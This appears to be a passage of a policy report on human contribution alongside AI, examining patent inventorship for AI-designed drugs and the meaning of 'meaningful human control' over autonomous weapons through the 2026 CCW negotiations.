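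How much recognition should count therefore seems to depend on how much the AI left for the person to discover. Someone who receives 500 unexplained structures and works out which one is valuable has done more than someone who receives one structure with a correct explanation of why it will work. In Anthropic's campaign, more than a quarter of the designs bound to their targets, so a person could find a good one mainly by reading the test results. As AI systems get better at predicting which molecules will work, recognition will be a weaker basis for calling anyone the inventor.

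### The actual deviser in Britain and Europe

In *Yeda v. Rhone-Poulenc* (2007), the House of Lords said that the "actual deviser" in British patent law is the natural person who came up with the inventive concept, which is the heart of the invention and needn't include every feature in the claims. This test could help someone who had the main idea and left the details to AI. It gives our chemist little help, because in a patent on a new molecule the structure is likely to be the heart of the invention. The German standard from the DABUS case looks easier to meet, and choosing the target, starting the search and testing the results might be enough.

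European patent offices seldom examine any of this. Under its rules, the European Patent Office does not verify whether the applicant has named the right inventor, and the DABUS cases showed that the British and German offices similarly accept the applicant's word. In Britain, only a person with a better right to the patent can have it revoked on the ground that it went to the wrong owner, so a rival that just wants to sell the drug can't use that ground. In the United States, such a rival can argue that the patent is invalid because it names the wrong inventors, as Novopharm did over AZT. A company that exaggerates its chemist's role therefore takes a bigger risk in the United States than in Britain.

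### The incentive to overstate the human part

An applicant who admits that no human conceived the invention gets no American patent, but one who names a chemist as the inventor will probably face no questions about it. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. In its 2025 guidance, it tells examiners to reject applications over AI only if they list an AI system or another non-human as an inventor. In the slightly tougher 2024 guidance, it warned applicants that they might have to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution, and reminded examiners that they could ask for information. Even so, it expected that applicants would "rarely need" to submit anything about inventorship.

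Inventors must normally sign a statement that they believe they are the original inventors. This should deter outright lies, but it won't do much to stop inventors from overstating their contribution in good faith. A chemist who picked a molecule from a list may sincerely describe this as designing a drug, and the employer has an incentive to agree.

An error in naming the inventors can invalidate a patent if somebody later challenges it in court. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, which the Federal Circuit decided on 2 April 2026, Fortress Iron had left a Chinese co-inventor, Hua-Ping Huang, off two patents on railings and couldn't find him when it wanted to correct them. According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries April 8, 2026* (2026), the court held that Huang was entitled to notice and a chance to be heard before a judge could order any correction. The patents therefore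 couldn't be corrected, which made them invalid, as Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports. In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed that May, the company said it had since found Huang and asked the patent office to add him.

The case had nothing to do with AI, but Goldstein and Holman see a risk in it for drug companies. A company might eventually find Huang, but it can never name an AI system as an inventor on a patent. They argue that if the AI supplied an essential part of the idea, the patent names the wrong inventors and nobody can correct it. The comparison isn't exact, because the statute requires a patent to name every *individual* who invented, and an AI system isn't an individual, so leaving it out omits nobody. The greater danger is that a court will find that the chemist never conceived the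 molecule. The patent would then fail anyway, because there would be no one to name in the chemist's place.

A challenger would have better evidence than in most inventorship disputes. Many AI systems record prompts and replies, which may show that the structure first appeared in a reply. Companies also publicise what their AI can do. Insilico Medicine reported in 2025 that it had used AI to find both a new target for a lung disease and the drug rentosertib, which acts on it. An announcement like that may attract investors, but a rival's lawyers could quote it in court. The announcement wouldn't settle the matter, since Goldstein and Holman decline to say who invented rentosertib without hearing from the researchers.

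Many exaggerated claims would probably survive, because American courts presume that a patent is valid and a challenger must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. If judges accept that AI is only a tool, the record of prompts may do no harm. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that, until judges decide, buyers and investors should treat uncertainty about who contributed what as a separate risk and price it in. That seems sensible, and a buyer can ask to see the AI records before paying, whereas the patent office seldom asks for them.

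Goldstein and Holman would remove any reason for companies to exaggerate what their chemists did. They want Congress to let the "legal or equitable owner" of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor, and to abolish the inventor's oath. But this would also end the requirement that a human conceived the invention. Unless a contract settled this, courts would have to decide whether a molecule from a rented AI system belongs to the chemist's employer or to the company that built the AI.

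## Weapons: what meaningful human control means

Campaigners and many governments favour a standard of *meaningful human control* over weapons. It concerns what people can determine, limit or stop in an attack, not who deserves credit for the result. People have to do enough before the weapon fires, whereas a court can spend years working out who conceived a molecule, and somebody loses a patent if it gets the answer wrong.

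The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are legal. The British government had just promised Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. The two statements needn't conflict, because somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a government could describe almost any weapon as under human control. Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule that out.

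The group was worried about attacks that no person had really decided on, because nobody had considered the particular target or who was near it. Having a person press a button doesn't remove this worry. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) imagine someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without deciding anything about the attack. In a 2015 briefing, Article 36 likewise asks for more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

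Article 36 also had an objection that better software wouldn't resolve. The law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and no formula determines when harm becomes excessive. In the group's view, this rule has force because people who could break it choose to follow it, so even a machine that always picked lawful targets would change what the law is.

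Horowitz and Scharre call this the maximalist position, because it makes human control a legal requirement in its own right. On the other main view, control is only a means of complying with existing law. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problems would remain if an autonomous weapon complied with the law, and find three in the literature. There might be no one to hold accountable for a malfunction, people might stop feeling morally responsible for killing, and a faulty weapon could hit many wrong targets before anyone intervened. Accountability and runaway failures seem the more solid concerns, since every weapon fails sometimes. In 2003, for example, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots.

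### Four attempts at a definition

Article 36 set out three requirements. The people planning and carrying out an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who plan and carry it out must also be accountable for what happens. The group wanted these requirements met for every *individual attack*. One attack can include several targets, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon goes on to further attacks that each require someone to consider the target and context again. Article 36 didn't explain where one attack ends and the next begins, which matters a good deal for weapons that search for their own targets.

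In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, called for a stricter standard, under which commanders would have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Most weapons in history would fail this standard, so it does little to show what is new about autonomous ones.

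They looked instead at how people use weapons today, and concluded that control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. The weapon's makers have designed and tested it, and the operators have had the training, so that people can control it effectively.

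Unlike the button-presser, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets this standard, even though everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. The definition is realistic, but its method assumes that people already have enough control over weapons whose use is uncontroversial. That would make it hard to show that one of those weapons should never have been accepted.

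Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, set requirements for before, during and after an attack. Before it, engineers should make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and armed forces should train people to use it. During the attack, the people using the weapon need accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. They must also act in time and be able to intervene in time. Afterwards, someone must be accountable. An advantage of this approach is that it counts earlier work by a person who may have little to do in the last few seconds. But each stage has its own requirements, so good testing doesn't excuse a commander who knows nothing about the target area.

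The ICRC recommends limits on the weapon itself, which are easier to check than what an operator knew. In 2021 it recommended that states restrict the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its use, and keep such weapons away from places where civilians are present. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present or nearby, or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC's reason is that a civilian bus carrying soldiers might go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military object.

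An inspector could verify many of these limits from a weapon's design and orders. But a commander could comply with all of them and still send out a weapon without thinking about what it might hit.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They build on the free will work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person acting out of a phobia fails to respond to reasons, while a brainwashed person responds to somebody else's reasons. The paper extends this view to decisions that people make through machines, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

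*Tracking* requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or hardware lie between a person and the effects. The system must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that meets this requirement would detect any children at the target, and would hold fire if their presence was a reason not to attack. Good results don't prove that a system meets it, because the system may be responding to something irrelevant. The philosophers describe an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies by relying on snow in the background.

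*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects because of their role. The person needn't be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

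Suppose an army has drones that search for mobile radars and attack them without human approval. One unit has a drone that holds fire whenever civilians are near the radar. Its programmers know its limits, including that it fails in fog, but they assume that any harm it does is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had no training and believes the drone works in all weather. On a clear day the drone does what it should, so it meets the tracking condition, but the tracing condition is not met because nobody both understands the drone and expects to answer for it.

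Another unit has a cruder drone that can't tell a military radar from a television van with a dish on the roof. The commander knows this, checks that the road is usually empty, accepts responsibility and launches. A television van turns up and the drone destroys it. Tracing holds because the commander understood the risk and took it, but tracking fails because the drone couldn't respond to the commander's good reason for sparing the van.

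The lack of a person pulling the trigger wasn't what went wrong in either case. With a trained commander, the better drone would meet both conditions while choosing its own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view, which they attribute to Peter Asaro among others, that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They also think existing military procedures are not enough, because ordering a commander to take responsibility doesn't give the commander the knowledge to do so. People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Closing the road to civilian traffic would have made the cruder drone much safer, just as separate lanes would help a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists.

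Under the theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are. The two philosophers accept this odd result. Such control makes the commander clearly culpable, but it doesn't make the attack lawful. Someone also has to decide whose reasons the weapon should track, which the theory leaves open. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), engineers still lacked a general account of the properties a system needs to meet the theory's two conditions.

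### Judgment instead of control

The United States sets its own standard in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive replaced the 2012 policy and kept its system of senior approvals. It treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) explains.

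Michael Horowitz, who had written about meaningful human control with Scharre, presented the new version for the Pentagon. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

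A person may finish exercising judgment before a weapon is launched, whereas control is power over the weapon itself, which the person can lose later. A commander who weighs the evidence carefully and then launches a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but can no longer control what happens. Someone who approves every shot as soon as a computer suggests it has some control, because they could refuse, but isn't exercising judgment. A state that has promised only judgment can therefore field a weapon that nobody can control after launch, provided that somebody made a sound decision to launch it. The word "appropriate" gives the state even more freedom, since the appropriate level of judgment may be very low when an incoming missile is seconds away.

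The gap is narrower in practice than in wording, because the directive requires a good deal of human control. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Some soldiers prefer to talk about judgment because they think machines don't have it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately took responsibility, and now argues that AI should inform such decisions in ground combat but never make them. The story supports the case for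 human accountability better than the case for human accuracy, because Ramos's judgment was wrong and Ramos concedes that an AI system might have noticed contradictions in the evidence.

The American standard may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version.

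The Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If enacted, the bill would make it harder for a president to drop the standard by memorandum. It wouldn't make the standard clearer, because it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out.

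### A mine, a ship's defences and a loitering munition

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to a specific weapon. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In this example, the drone is programmed to spend one hour looking for air defence radars in a ten-kilometre square.

| | Acoustic naval mine | Ship's automatic missile defence | Loitering munition |
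|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide beforehand | The sound that sets it off, and where to lay it | What counts as a threat, and when to switch the system on | The type of target, the area and the hour |
| Time before it may fire | Months or years | Often seconds after a threat appears | Up to an hour |
| What else it might hit | A civilian ship that sounds similar | A friendly or civilian aircraft | Anyone near the radar |
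| Whether people can stop it | Only if it has a remote switch | Yes, if they are quick enough | Only while the radio link works |

The ship's defences meet nearly every test. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised systems of this kind to defend ships, vehicles or bases, and most people have accepted them for decades. The crew choose when to turn the system on and can turn it off, and few things over the open sea behave like an incoming missile. Missiles are military objectives by nature, so they fall within the ICRC's limit on targets. The Pentagon's directive exempts such systems from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people.

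Only the robot arms control committee's demand for time to deliberate clearly rules out the ship's system, and that is a reason to doubt the demand. But the aircraft lost in 2003 are a warning that supervision has limits. An operator with only seconds to notice that a "missile" is a friendly plane may not use the off switch in time.

The naval mine does worst, although it is the oldest of the three technologies. The navy can trace a mine back to whoever laid it. That person may have made an informed decision that day, but six months later the information is out of date. A mine can't respond to a ceasefire or tell a patrol vessel from a fishing boat with a similar-sounding engine, so tracking fails. Without a remote switch, nobody can make the timely intervention that Roff and Moyes would require. The American directive avoids the problem by excluding mines.

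*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, cites the 1907 Hague convention on sea mines as a precedent for time limits. The convention covers mines that explode on contact and allows unanchored ones only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

The definitions differ most on the loitering munition. UNIDIR mentions an existing one, the Harpy, which operates without human approval of the specific target. Our commander has chosen a kind of target and a place but doesn't know which radar the munition will find or what will be beside it. Article 36 wants people to know why a specific object has become a target, so the commander probably fails its test, even though the munition can explode only once and so makes only one attack. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether the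 commander knows enough to ensure that the attack is lawful. The commander seems to know enough over a desert with no civilians, but probably not over a town, where an army might put a radar on a block of flats.

The ICRC would distinguish between the desert and the town in much the same way. A military radar is an acceptable target, and the commander has limited the time and the area, but civilians in the town would count against using the weapon. Roff and Moyes would also want a working radio link, which the enemy may jam. Under the directive, the munition could be used with the right approvals as long as it stopped at the end of the hour.

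The length of a time limit matters less than how much could change before it expires. Little may change in an empty desert over an hour, but a column of refugees can reach a road junction in ten minutes. UNIDIR also notes that someone could reactivate a weapon every time its limit expired. The limit would then add no human control unless that person also had to check again what was in the area.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

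People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about what humans should control. Article 36 means control over individual attacks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) uses it to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. UNIDIR lists control over the whole weapon system as another possibility. It also notes that some people think good design and reliability provide enough control, even if nobody approves each target.

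Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that seems to settle the matter while everyone means something different by it. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, supports the standard but thinks it "useless, and potentially harmful" without refinement. For example, an officer deciding whether to launch a loitering munition over a town can't work out the answer from the word "meaningful", and two governments could both endorse the standard but give opposite orders about the launch.

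UNIDIR replies that the law of war already relies on terms that its treaties don't define, such as "unnecessary suffering". A broad phrase also gives diplomats without technical training something to discuss, doesn't go out of date with each new sensor, and can cover both a pilot with seconds to act and a planner with weeks. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini also prefer to debate what control should consist of rather than which weapons count as autonomous.

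This is a good defence of using the phrase to open negotiations. Many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion in 2014, and a precise definition would probably have driven some of them away at that stage. The wording that later emerged in the UN talks, "human judgement and control", includes both sides' preferred nouns. The defence is weaker for a treaty that relies on the phrase alone. Military manuals and legal argument have given content to undefined terms in older treaties, but that took decades, and armies are buying these weapons now. The ICRC's approach doesn't require a choice, since it still uses the general phrase, as in its November 2026 statement *Autonomous weapons*, and also proposes limits on targets that an officer could apply.

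## Weapons: what the law requires and what states agreed in 2026

No treaty in force explicitly requires meaningful human control over weapons. Armed forces must follow older rules about attacks in general, whose drafters assumed that people would make the decisions. In September 2026 a UN expert group in Geneva agreed on a nonbinding text about autonomous weapons and the human role in using them. Governments removed several of the text's more concrete safeguards during the last week of talks.

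### The duties that already apply

Four duties under international humanitarian law (IHL) matter most for an autonomous weapon:

- *Distinction*: an attacker must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim only at the military ones.
- *Proportionality*: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
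- *Precautions in attack*: the people who plan an attack or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.
- *Legal review*: a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

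All four appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States, Israel and Turkey haven't joined. Distinction, proportionality and the basic precautions bind those countries anyway as customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states. Lawyers disagree about whether custom also requires legal reviews.

A machine can't owe any of these duties, so a person has to make the judgements they require. In September 2025 Pakistan's delegation in Geneva distinguished judgement from control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21. Judgement means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting or stopping the attack, or changing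 its method or target.

Before launching the loitering munition that will spend an hour searching a ten-kilometre square for air defence radars, the commander has to judge what else is likely to be in the square and how much civilian harm destroying a radar would justify. If refugees then drive into the square, the commander must call off the attack, but only if that is feasible. Armies lawfully fire many missiles that nobody can recall. The law therefore assumes that someone knows enough to make these judgements, but it doesn't specify how long before impact they may make them.

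### The draft of December 2025

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group was to work out the contents first and leave open whether they would become a treaty. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the expected result as a non-binding text.

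The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. The central sentence of the 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that these weapons comply with international law. The draft then lists five measures by which states "should" ensure this.

The draft says states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control. A human has to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, and give due regard to ethics. The radar-hunting munition would need an officer responsible for it and someone who has considered whether using it is lawful. The draft doesn't say when that person must consider this, so the gap in existing law remains.

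The people responsible for using the weapon must also be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately". One way to do this is to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. The munition already has all four limits, because it searches only for radars, for an hour, in one square, and can explode only once. A drone with several missiles would need a limit on how many it could fire before someone reassessed the situation.

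Under another measure, the system must not be able to alter its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. If the munition found no radars, it couldn't widen its search to the next valley or start treating lorries with aerials as targets, though it could presumably still change course to avoid a hill.

States should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition that has lost its radio link still complies if a timer destroys it at the end of the hour. A timer limits the damage, but it doesn't let anyone intervene when the refugees arrive. Roff and Moyes, for instance, would require that people be able to intervene.

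Finally, states should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. This partly repeats the limits on area and targets, but the stated purpose here is to protect civilians.

Elsewhere the draft prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Before deploying a weapon, states should review its legality, test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They should review the weapon again if they significantly change how it finds and engages targets. The draft also rules out transferring responsibility or accountability to machines.

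In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the convergence among states but called the draft "not an end in itself". At that point, most of the measures still seemed fairly secure.

### The report of 4 September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September and adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The following week, Robert in den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting for November's review conference. The United Nations transcribed that presentation in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them.

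States also disputed the order of the words. The December draft used "human judgement and control", in which "human" can describe both nouns, while the report uses "control and human judgment". According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan were among the countries that defended the old order, because under the new one a machine might exercise the control without any human involvement. The magazine attributes the change to the United States and others. France nevertheless takes the report to mean that humans exercise control over these systems, and Italy told the preparatory meeting that they may do so "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could well include limits that a person set before launch, which many academic definitions also count as control. But on a literal reading, the control might be the software that keeps the munition inside its square, and a human might have judged only that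 the mission was lawful.

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the report covers. As quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), these are weapons and components that are together "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a United Nations transcript from the day of adoption, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. A system also counts if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects in that category to engage. The radar-hunting munition therefore fits the description, but a weapon sent against one particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves seems to fall outside it.

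In the EJIL: Talk! article, the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this description may cover too much. In a network of sensors and computers, almost any component might be capable of contributing to an attack, so a state might have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon. The chair thought the wording meant the same as earlier drafts. Sari's worry seems reasonable for a network whose parts change roles from one attack to the next, but it hardly applies to a self-contained drone.

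### What the group removed, and who objected

The ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit was one of the most important losses from the text. According to 한겨레21, Israel proposed on 2 September to keep only the part about limiting effects. It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort before an attack to assess the expected harm, using the information available, but doesn't make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of using it. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already confined these weapons to lawful uses. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text, had drawn no objections from any delegation before and fully reflected existing law.

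Israel had a point about the wording, because Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the treaty requires, but doesn't mention anticipating those effects. Yet a commander who can't anticipate what a weapon will do can't weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, so proportionality requires anticipating effects even though the treaty doesn't state this separately. The American objection was a weak reason for deletion, since much of the report restates existing law.

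By June 2026 the draft also contained a clause under which states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what their autonomous weapons do. Russia, India and Israel said terms like "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already used in AI and robotics, and proposed how to define them for autonomous weapons. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Turkey called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that it wasn't asking for that.

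On 3 September the chair tried to save the clause by adding explanations of its terms (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The adopted report contains none of those terms. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays an account from anonymous sources that American and Russian diplomats deleted "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours of negotiations. This fits Austria's complaint that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The American role is less certain than the Russian one because Russia had openly objected to the clause.

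Brazil later complained that every previous version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. The December draft uses none of those words, so the clause was less settled than Brazil implied.

The chair deleted a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but still supported the text.

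The ban on a weapon changing its own mission parameters seems to have stayed in the draft until the final evening. Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that a paragraph in the draft allowed autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The adopted report does not require a person to approve material changes. Norway explained that this and several other measures hadn't matured enough in time.

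The limit on the number of engagements also disappeared, as did the reference to ethics and the new legal review after a weapon's targeting functions change. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons. That may be true, but software is much easier to modify than a gun barrel, so a single review before deployment could soon be out of date.

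The report still refers to legal reviews and keeps the principle that states can't transfer accountability to a machine. It also still requires that people can understand the use and expected effects of an autonomous weapon in different circumstances. Norway welcomed its provisions on reducing bias. Timely deactivation and the limits on targets, duration and area probably remain in some form, since no delegation at the preparatory meeting listed them among the losses. But the ICRC complained that the report restates general rules instead of giving the specific guidance that people developing and using the weapons need.

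### How states read the report

Turkey joined the consensus conditionally. It declared that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and don't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It interprets "must" throughout the text as referring only to each state's existing obligations. Turkey also doesn't want the work to lead to a binding instrument.

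The declaration's point about constant control is fairly uncontroversial, because few of the proposals in Geneva would have required such control. Its more important claim is that control adds nothing to IHL. The report makes this reading easy by tying control to compliance with existing law. On that view, a state that follows the law has by definition kept enough control, so a lawful attack could not fail a separate test of control.

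Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with IHL, but wants its forms and methods "left up to states to decide". It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Austria objects that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine the law. Under Russia's approach, two armies could use the same munition over the same town, one with a radio link and a legal adviser and the other with neither. Both could report that they had kept human control, and other states could not easily contradict them.

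The United States was much more positive about the text and singled out the paragraphs on control and human judgment as "critical advances in our collective thinking". It proposed more work on how existing law applies, with smaller expert groups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also wanted the talks to continue and warned against stigmatising new technology.

Austria called the report's ambition "quite below our expectations", and Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. The ICRC valued the principle that "control and human judgment must be retained in the use of force", but considered the report a missed opportunity, partly because it omits bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also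 said the report doesn't "fully reflect the breadth of progress" in the group, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

Most of the dissatisfied states shared that last view, which helps explain why they accepted the cuts. Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African members, had said they wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiations. Norway argued that the group had needed only a starting point, though it thought finding "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie" was still to come.

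Singapore raised the main practical doubt about moving quickly. It said a binding treaty might be the gold standard but would hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. That is a serious problem, because the treaty wouldn't restrain those states. But waiting for all the major producers to join gives each of them a veto, and major producers used it at the September session.

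### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the committee responsible, had proposed negotiating a treaty and finishing a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations each year. A group of seven countries had wanted the draft finished a year earlier (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

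States that wanted binding rules didn't get a mandate to negotiate them. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the conference extended the expert group's work on a text until 2028 and left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The Reuters account in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing".

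States therefore kept Schialer's date but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The group still has a deadline and has to produce a text, which is more than an indefinite discussion. But the group will presumably need consensus to recommend a binding instrument, so any state that blocked a negotiating mandate in November could block the recommendation in 2028.

### What an outsider could check

Even a binding text would need measures that somebody outside the armed forces could verify. The table lists the control measures in the December draft and traceability from the June draft, on the assumption that an inspector has access to the weapon and its records.

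| Measure | In the September report? | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Yes, reworded | Very little, because the measure restates the goal |
| A human assesses the legal obligations | In general terms | Who signed the assessment and when, but not how carefully they thought |
| People can anticipate the effects | Softened, so that people can understand them | Test results, if states agree on a pass mark |
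| Limits on targets, duration and area | Probably, in some form | The mission settings and, afterwards, the flight records |
| Limit on the number of engagements | No | The settings and the number of shots |
| No significant change of parameters without a human | No | The software and its record of changes |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Probably, in some form | Whether it works in a trial |
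| Traceability | No | Whether records exist and are complete |

Several of the measures the group removed are among the easiest to check. An inspector can count shots, or compare a munition's search area at launch with the area it searched. But nobody can measure "control and human judgment" without first agreeing on what would count as too little. Words like "adequately" and "significantly" cause a similar but smaller problem, which states could fix by setting numbers for each type of weapon.

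Limits that are easy to check can still do little to protect civilians. A weapon limited to three engagements could kill a hundred people in each, and a commander can stay within every limit without considering who lives in the area. The legal assessment addresses that problem more directly, but an inspector would see only the paperwork. A workable agreement would probably need both the limits and the assessment.

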